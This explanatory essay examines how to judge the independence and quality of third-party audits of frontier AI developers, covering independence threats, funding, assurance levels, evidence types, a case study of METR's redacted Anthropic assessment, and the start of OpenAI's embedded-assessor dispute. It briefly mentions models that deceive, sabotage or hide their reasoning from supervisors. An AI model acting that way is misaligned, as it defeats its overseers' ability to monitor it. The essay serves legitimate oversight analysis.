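# How to judge whether a third-party AI audit is independent and sound: the sources of evidence

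## What independence and quality mean in an AI audit, and what can show them

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside auditor uses non-public information to check the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. The idea comes from older fields, especially financial auditing, in which outsiders examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that investors, customers and officials can use without seeing the material themselves. Audits of AI developers are recent and still few. They concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the state of the art. Readers of an audit report must decide how far to believe it, usually without access to anything the auditor saw. That decision depends on whether the auditor was able to find much and was free to report what it found.

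### An audit and a test of one model

The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit into two activities. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises properties of a system or an organisation. Testing a model involves only evaluation, and covers only that model. Testers give it tasks and record, for example, whether it can write working exploit code. An auditor also wants to know whether the company followed its own rule for releasing the model, who approved the release, whether customers get the same safety filters that the testers saw, and what other models the company runs.

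The wider scope matters because a test can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. A developer keeps many models (research versions, custom versions for particular customers, internal tools with wide permissions), and the flagship that the testers saw may behave better than the others. The developer may change the system after the test, by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when a program chains its outputs together over a long task. And a company may guard its public interface well but leave the stored model weights exposed, so a thief could get the model without the safeguards that the testers examined.

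Developers describe third-party work more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes it as complementing internal teams "where appropriate", both in assessing what a model can do and in assessing the measures that limit the danger. Brundage and colleagues found a similar emphasis in practice. As of December 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception, and gave comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. By the paper's definition, most third-party assessment of AI does not qualify as an audit.

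### Audit quality

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count hers as one of the two most cited definitions. Put a serious safety problem in place of the accounting breach, and it carries over to AI:

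audit quality = (chance of finding a problem that exists) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

Suppose that auditors A and B each examine 100 developers, all of which have a serious problem. Auditor A finds 80 of the problems but reports only half of them because it is afraid of losing clients. Auditor B finds 40 and reports them all. Both publish 40 problems (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4), so the number of published problems can't show how the auditors differ. A needs protection from its clients so that it can report what it finds, while B needs better staff or deeper access so that it can find more, and a reform designed for one would not fix the other's weakness.

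In real cases, outsiders also don't know how many developers have a serious problem. If only half did, an auditor who found 80% of the problems and reported every one would also publish 40 problems per 100 audits.

The same arithmetic shows how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and an auditor of quality 0.4 who never raises a false alarm audits them all. The auditor finds 20 of the problems and issues 80 clean reports, 30 of them for developers that do have a problem. A clean report therefore still leaves a 37.5% chance of a hidden problem. With an auditor of quality 0.9, that chance drops to about 9% (5 of 55), even if the report is worded identically.

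DeAngelo's product doesn't account for false alarms. An auditor who accused every developer would score a perfect 1, yet AI evaluators can overestimate a dangerous capability as well as miss one. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, prefer to define quality by accuracy. They ran a policy-capturing study, which infers what people value from how they judge a series of described cases. The participants were members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. They valued accuracy most, followed closely by the quality of the auditor's communication. DeFond and Zhang's 2014 definition, which along with DeAngelo's is one of the two most cited, treats quality as a matter of degree. The more assurance an audit gives that the financial reporting is good, the better the audit.

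DeAngelo wrote of the "market assessed" probability, meaning the probability that users of audits believe in. Investors cannot watch an auditor at work, so they act on its reputation. Their belief may be close to the true probability or far from it, and a survey of audit users cannot show which.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when the developer's money, access or pressure does not influence its conclusions. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider who knows its ties to the developer and the terms of the audit would expect its conclusions to be free of that influence. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may still write a harsh and honest report, while one with no ties may soften findings out of deference.

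In DeAngelo's product, skill roughly corresponds to the chance of finding a problem and independence to the chance of reporting it, but a lack of independence can also lower the chance of finding one. An auditor who would rather not find a problem stops looking early, and a developer that controls access can steer the auditor away from its worst system.

Accountants have a standard list of five threats to independence, set out in the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024). The code has one set of independence standards for audits and reviews and another for other assurance work, which would presumably cover an accountant's check on a developer's safety claims. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of study notes for accountancy students, defines the five threats. The AI examples below are illustrations.

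- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement. An evaluator holds shares in the developer, or needs the developer's permission to test its next model.
- *Self-review*: the auditor has to judge its own earlier work. A firm helps a developer design its tests for knowledge of biological weapons, then audits the developer and relies on those tests.
- *Advocacy*: the auditor promotes the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluator argues before a legislature that a developer's voluntary safeguards make a new law unnecessary, then audits the safeguards.
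- *Familiarity*: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. The obvious case is an embedded assessor, an auditor's employee who works inside the developer with access to some internal systems and staff, and who after some months has friends on the team under examination.
- *Intimidation*: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor. A developer hints that a harsh report will end the evaluator's early access, or that its lawyers will read the confidentiality agreement strictly.

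An outsider could in principle learn about all five circumstances. They give grounds for doubt but prove nothing about any particular conclusion. Because rule-makers can't observe an auditor's reasons, rules on independence mostly address appearance, by banning such circumstances or requiring their disclosure.

Some of the usual conflict-of-interest bans are hard to apply to AI audits. Many people competent to audit a frontier developer used to work for one and hold equity in it, and former staff of a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the developer and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent former employees serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They concede that the lead auditor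 could then be in charge in name only, while the subcontractor does the real work.

### Who audits frontier developers, and who pays

Government institutes and a small number of private organisations do most third-party AI auditing in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July. The private organisations include non-profits such as METR, which in 2025 reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Transluce, a research laboratory in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic, which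 are competitors, have also assessed each other's systems, an arrangement that fits none of the usual categories.

Governments fund their institutes, while private evaluators rely on a mix of funding sources. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropy has helped to fill the funding gap but is unpredictable and too small to support a field of any size. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

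The developer-pays problem is that when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. A flat fee doesn't remove that reason, because the auditor could still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial regulators use benchmarks under which an audit firm's independence comes into question if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees.

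Frontier AI has too few potential clients for an auditor to stay under both benchmarks on that work alone. Brundage and colleagues list seven companies with relevant safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. An auditor that served all seven for equal fees and had no other income would get about 14% of its revenue from each, which is over the stricter benchmark. With six clients, each share would exceed both benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other lines of business. They also want research into payment models that avoid direct dependence on clients, with progress by the end of 2026.

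One such proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, is a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the first money. A pooled fund would make an auditor less dependent on any single developer, but developers as a group would still be paying for their own scrutiny through a body they founded. It would also do nothing about access to models, which for many evaluators is scarcer than funding. An organisation that takes no money from a developer still cannot work if the developer stops sharing its unreleased models, so the self-interest threat remains even when there is no fee.

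### Criteria for AI audits

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals most directly with these terms. Its full title calls it a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. The Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its public launch in San Diego, said a new standard would be released there. Brundage and colleagues call AEF-1 the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and cite it for several rules. Payment may not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour being studied and what counts as success, and they need not limit themselves to validating the developer's own approach. Brundage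 and colleagues also cite AEF-1 for the principle that a clear agreement should specify what the auditor may use its access for.

The payment rule stops a developer from buying a particular finding, but the auditor still receives a flat fee and can still hope for the contract to be renewed. Brundage and colleagues say the rule is not sufficient.

Their own scheme would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The report should state what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly says, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods openly and hold back only sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or details of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards.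 Somebody also has to enforce such rules. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, wants professional associations for AI assurance that vet their members, investigate complaints and expel offenders.

An audit's depth is separate from the terms on which the auditor works. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for depth, which are useful mainly because each comes with a statement of what the auditor still takes on trust.

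| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor works from | What the auditor takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outside access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | The developer's statements, largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems, safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas represent the rest, and that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor |
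| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That no way of cheating exists which even well-resourced verification experts do not know |

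The authors call their cost figures loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that if heavy investment began soon, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

In a sample AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through the ordinary interface produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That can be true even if the developer has a more dangerous model that the auditor did not test. An AAL-2 auditor could also report, for instance, that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither level can rule out deliberate concealment, and some older professions would not call AAL-1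 work an audit.

The levels also determine when the developer must stop paying for the audit. AAL-1 requires standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, a spread of revenue across clients and disclosed terms of engagement. AAL-3 is the first level at which the money must come from a source other than the developer. The developer may therefore pay at the two levels that are currently achievable, which are also the levels at which the auditor accepts the most without verification. There is a practical case for this order, since a young field needs income. But readers can use a label such as "AAL-2" mainly to judge how likely the auditor is to find a problem, and much less to judge whether the auditor would report it.

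Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes these criteria. They know the work well, but they also have a stake in the criteria because their organisations already do such audits or would do them.

### Four kinds of evidence

To judge a particular audit, a reader can draw on four kinds of evidence, which differ in what the reader can observe directly.

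Audit documentation is the contract, plan, working papers and report that show what the auditor did and why it concluded what it did. The contract sets out who pays, what is out of scope, and whether the developer has a redaction right, the power to remove information from the published report. The report contains what the auditor was willing or allowed to state in public. It may omit problems that the developer fixed before publication, so a short list of findings can come from a productive audit as well as a lazy one. The working papers, the auditor's own file of procedures, evidence and reasoning, would show the difference because they include findings left out of the report. Auditors normally do not publish working papers. In US financial auditing a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reads a selection of them, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body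 for AI. Most contracts between developers and evaluators are also confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release.

Observer reports are accounts of how an audit went by staff, former staff, journalists and outside researchers who saw part of it or studied its terms. They describe conduct that published documents may leave out. For example, a staff member may know that the auditor asked for a set of logs and never got them, or that a paragraph disappeared from the report after a phone call. But each observer saw only part of the audit, and those who speak up are not a random sample, since a grievance makes people more likely to do so and a confidentiality agreement makes them less likely.

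An expert panel is a group of specialists who score the same audit against set criteria. The scores are the panellists' opinions, so they are a perception-based measure, like a survey or a count of complaints. Panellists base those opinions mostly on what the developer and the auditor chose to publish. When they have all read the same documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an omission in the documents misleads them all in the same direction.

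Hard records, such as computer logs, payments, court filings and repeated measurements, are evidence made or kept without relying on anyone's opinion of the audit. They show events or the state of the world. For financial audits, Rajgopal and colleagues collected by hand the allegations against auditors in enforcement releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and in class actions that the courts had not dismissed. These filings tie specific accusations to specific audits, but they cover only the audits that somebody suspected and pursued, so they miss failures that went unnoticed.

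A back-check goes further, because someone else repeats a sample of the auditor's measurements whether or not anybody suspects a fault. It can show what share of the existing problems the auditor found, which counting reports cannot. In the example of the two auditors, a complete back-check would find 100 problems, the working papers would show 80 findings for A and 40 for B, and the reports would show 40 for each. Together, these counts distinguish the timid auditor (A) from the unskilled one (B). Back-checking an AI audit is difficult in practice because the second tester needs the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools around it, and the developer controls all of them.

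## METR's assessment of Anthropic: what a published report shows when evidence is withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic let METR see a great deal of internal data, then removed most of the best evidence from the public version. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions, an outline of how it reached them, and a description of what is missing.

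METR took up the question because AI systems that greatly speed up AI development could suddenly lead to extreme and risky capabilities. Outsiders would have little warning, since the work happens inside AI companies, which may keep their most advanced models internal for months.

### What METR did and on what terms

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them figures on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. They saw how much computing power Anthropic devoted to training in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for future models. They also interviewed the staff responsible. METR calls this access unprecedented.

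METR assessed how a whole company makes progress, which goes well beyond testing a model. But Anthropic supplied the data. METR could question staff about a figure and compare it with other figures, but that is a weaker check than repeating the measurement.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR's website says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of a model. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR could presumably buy more, but it could not buy access to unreleased models.

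The two organisations also know each other well, which raises the familiarity threat. Going by METR's list of its posts, the two reports of 5 November brought its published reviews and tests of Anthropic's work to eight in just over a year. But METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and Anthropic still gave METR access to its data in August. One case can't prove that criticism has no consequences for an auditor, but it does count against the idea that a harsh review ends an auditor's access.

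The November assessment is easy to confuse with METR's other work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the assessment is separate from the embedded evaluators the company has promised to admit, and that it began well before them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement at length. METR's investigation of the year's hacking incidents is also separate. The redaction terms described below apply to the November reports and may not apply to embedded evaluators.

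### How much faster, and how sure

METR's main conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project hold this view, though METR reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement among them.

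The best-documented support for the estimate is a trend in test scores. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

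The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is statistical. It reflects uncertainty in the two growth rates due to the scatter of scores around their trends, with the index, the list of models and the October 2025 dividing line held fixed. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement, which has to allow for doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as whether the index measures the right thing. Nobody can recompute this wider range, though someone with the scores could recompute the statistical interval.

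Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that their training finished between July and October.

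The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small relative to the interval, but the extra models change the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't reproduce the evidence that best distinguishes a single jump from a lasting acceleration.

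The measured change in growth also depends on where the analyst places the break. Anthropic made a similar calculation in the spring, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at its model Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The second ratio is so large partly because very few models came after the later break, and one strong model can greatly steepen a line fitted to so few points. METR had more months and more models, which reduces the problem. But an analyst who places the break where the curve seems to bend will tend to overstate the change, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that.

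METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. The early rate is the ratio's denominator, so if a more normal rate in the example above had been 20 points a year, 28.5 points would be an acceleration of only 1.4. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently increased again and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

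METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. As a simple calculation, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which would mean AI's share has grown since then.

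The 80% is much harder to establish than the trend. Test scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. To explain the speedup, METR needed to know how Anthropic's researchers work and which methods produced the gains, and Anthropic had the strongest reasons to withhold that kind of information.

METR had not expected the marked acceleration it found, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. An auditor that finds something it did not expect is harder to suspect of reading its own beliefs into ambiguous data.

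### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, in line with an approach to risk assessment that METR had set out in October. METR disclosed both. It states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

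The report includes a table listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because clearer ones would reveal what Anthropic wanted to keep confidential.

The right to disclose redactions keeps readers from mistaking the published evidence for all the evidence. Suppose an auditor reaches a conclusion from ten pieces of evidence and the developer removes six. Without a notice, readers would think the conclusion rested on the remaining four, and might reject it as poorly supported or accept it for the wrong reasons. A notice lets them see that six pieces are missing and roughly what they concerned, but not whether each one supported or weakened the conclusion, or how strongly.

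METR distinguishes between being open about conclusions and being open about evidence. An auditor is open about its conclusions if it can publish what it believes, but it is open about evidence only if outsiders can assess the evidence themselves, reconcile it with what they know from elsewhere and reach their own view. METR says that its report is not open about evidence in this sense, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for such an important question.

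The missing pages are only part of the reason, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A log entry would settle whether a company ran a required test on a certain date, and readers would only need the auditor to report the entry honestly. When the evidence is ambiguous, honest and competent auditors can reach different answers, and another careful team might have settled on 1.4 or 2.6 from the same material.

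METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which thezvi regrets. Readers therefore have the least evidence for the claim METR is least confident in, which is also the claim that bears most directly on whether the acceleration will continue. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

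METR has dealt with redactions before, with less at stake. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it saw the report with and without redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies could redact material or drop out without public notice, but they had no right to approve the publication. METR stated in the report that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

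A third arrangement applied to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet the company's case relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised in public. METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave out the details. All these documents come from the same auditor and include some information about redactions, but they require very different amounts of trust from readers. A reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* could assume that the public evidence was nearly all that mattered, while in November 2026 the reader knows that it was the smaller part.

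### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," and acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publicly explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give competitors a roadmap, worsening the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still weighing it.

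The safety half of this argument is serious. If METR is right that AI now speeds up AI research considerably, a description of the methods would help every competitor, including any with weaker safeguards. The more alarming the finding, the more harm publishing the auditor's evidence would do, but the more the public needs to check it.

The same redactions serve both Anthropic's commercial interests and safety, so readers can't tell how many it would have made for safety alone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL says could be the largest offering ever, and the methods behind its speed-up are presumably among its most valuable secrets. METR's redaction summary quotes the company's explanation without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 METR had given its own opinion that the redactions were justified.

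McCandlish's argument also applies only to publication. A second auditor or a government inspector could read the withheld material under a duty of confidentiality without competitors learning anything. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose sending some full audit reports to regulators. So a reader can accept that Anthropic was right not to publish the evidence and still object if METR's staff remain the only outsiders who have assessed it.

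Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress within weeks. That analysis could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would again decide which ones.

### Why staff report a gain of 12 times

Anthropic's employees give a far larger number than METR. In interviews and informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, those who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The employees' figure and METR's acceleration of 1.9 can both be correct because they measure different things.

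The figure of 12 is a person's estimate of how many times more they produce with AI than they would without it. The figure of 1.9 is the growth of the company's test scores relative to their growth before October 2025, when staff were already using AI. If AI had already doubled a researcher's output in that earlier period, output 12 times higher than without AI would be only 6 times higher than in that period.

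A larger difference comes from the work that AI doesn't speed up. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run and for a share of the company's computers. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes only half of the work 12 times faster. The project now takes 50 + 50/12 days, or about 54, which is 1.85 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project takes 17.5 days, which is 5.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. These shares are invented, but they show that the overall speed-up depends heavily on the work AI doesn't speed up, and people may hardly think about that work when they rate their own productivity.

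Progress also grows more slowly than output. Researchers try their most promising ideas first, so a team that runs 12 times as many experiments will probably learn less than 12 times as much.

Infobae reports that METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. A few extreme answers can also distort an average. If nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, the mean is 12. In its May review, METR had raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey at Anthropic because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because of past METR research showing that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

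A better survey can solve part of the problem. In May, METR (2026) designed one that asked about speed and value separately. Speed can easily increase much more than value. Someone who uses AI to make 20 charts in the time 2 used to take is ten times faster by that measure, but if the extra 18 were barely worth making, the value of the work has hardly changed.

A count taken from the company's records doesn't depend on opinion, but it is useful only if it tracks progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert the figure into research output. He assumed that the new code was as good and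 as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 12 times | Staff's own productivity, October 2026 | Working without AI | Slack polls and interviews |
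| About 4 times (median) | Research staff's own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Working without AI | Anthropic's poll of 130 employees |
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2021–2024 | Anthropic's code records |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's effective output, from coding agents alone | Working without coding agents | Kwa's models, applied to the code figure |
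| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores | Growth before October 2025 | Benchmark results |

An auditor can infer from the polls that staff use AI heavily and believe it helps them a great deal. If most of them had reported no benefit, it would be hard to maintain that AI caused the acceleration, but their reports of a benefit don't establish that it did. METR counts the interviews and surveys as some support for the view that AI has doubled the pace of progress, while noting how hard they are to interpret. The auditor can't use them to decide how large the effect is. The benchmark trend shows how large the acceleration is, at least for well-specified tasks, but not what caused it.

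### The review of the August Risk Report

METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had assessed the dangers of the company's own models, and METR compared the public version with a private one and with the other data it had seen. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the danger becomes acute.

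Anthropic had publicly written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

The published numbers alone don't establish that verdict, so METR's criticism depends on material that the public can't see. Anthropic's August statement compared the company's pace with what it would have been without AI. METR's estimate of "about twice" compares the pace in October with the pace a year or more before, whatever the cause, so the two could both be true. The models also changed in between, since Anthropic finished training at least one of the unreleased ones after the August report came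 out.

The criticism is some evidence of METR's independence. An auditor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave it out, particularly in the month of a share sale, and Anthropic's redaction right did not stop METR from publishing it. This is better evidence than a declaration that the auditor is independent, but it is not conclusive, because an auditor can also gain standing from a critical finding, and outsiders cannot tell whether METR considered a harsher one.

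Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who described the investigators as her colleagues, went further than METR's published conclusions. thezvi quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy, the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. This is her reading and not METR's finding, but it shows how opinions inside an auditor can differ from its cautiously worded conclusions, which readers rarely get to see.

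### What a reader can check

A reader can use the report to check the terms of the work, including the dates, the kinds of data METR saw, Anthropic's right to redact and METR's right to disclose redactions. A reader can also check whether METR applied its standards evenly. It did so for staff surveys, distrusting them both in May, when Anthropic used one to argue that its models posed little risk, and in November, when they pointed to a dramatic speed-up.

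Readers can partly check the score trend. METR's chart includes the internal models, so a reader could estimate the scores from it, move the dividing line or drop a model, and see how the ratio of 1.9 changes. That would test the arithmetic but not the scores. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 and then 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. Their agreement with METR's is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these estimates rely on Anthropic's measurements and would be affected by any error in them.

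Tests of public models offer a more independent comparison, because other researchers can run their own tests on the same models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's evidence on how well publicly available models can do the kinds of work that AI research involves. Such results can show whether AI is becoming good enough to speed up research, and can make METR's account of Anthropic more or less believable, but they can't show how fast Anthropic is moving. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, outsiders could also compare the models' scores with those on METR's chart, provided somebody reveals which codename belongs to which product.

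Readers have to take the rest on trust. They have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate data and left out no important model or measurement. They also have to trust METR's reading of ambiguous evidence that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, that there are no bottlenecks, and that the August report understated the pace, as well as its assurance that it has described every redaction that mattered. METR's record of unwelcome findings is a reason to believe that it reported what it found, but to estimate how much it missed, someone else would have to examine Anthropic with at least the same access.

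## OpenAI's embedded assessors: what insiders and outside observers report

METR's work at Anthropic produced a long report that readers could examine, but at OpenAI people were arguing about the auditors' independence before the auditors had published anything. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. About six weeks earlier, it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, one of whom had been its main technical contact with METR. Until the assessors report, outsiders have to judge the programme from its published terms and from the accounts of people who saw some part of it, several of whom are in open dispute with the company.

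### From Altman's pledge to the dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on X to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who publishes as thezvi, judges what followed against that promise in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the end of the month OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company can satisfy that wording without giving the auditor access like an employee's.

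Meanwhile OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that the company's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security staff asked Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal in chats with an outside safety researcher, who denies leaking anything to The Information. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

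The three say they spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry and warning against designs that would hide a model's reasoning from the people supervising it. Korbak was also the company's technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

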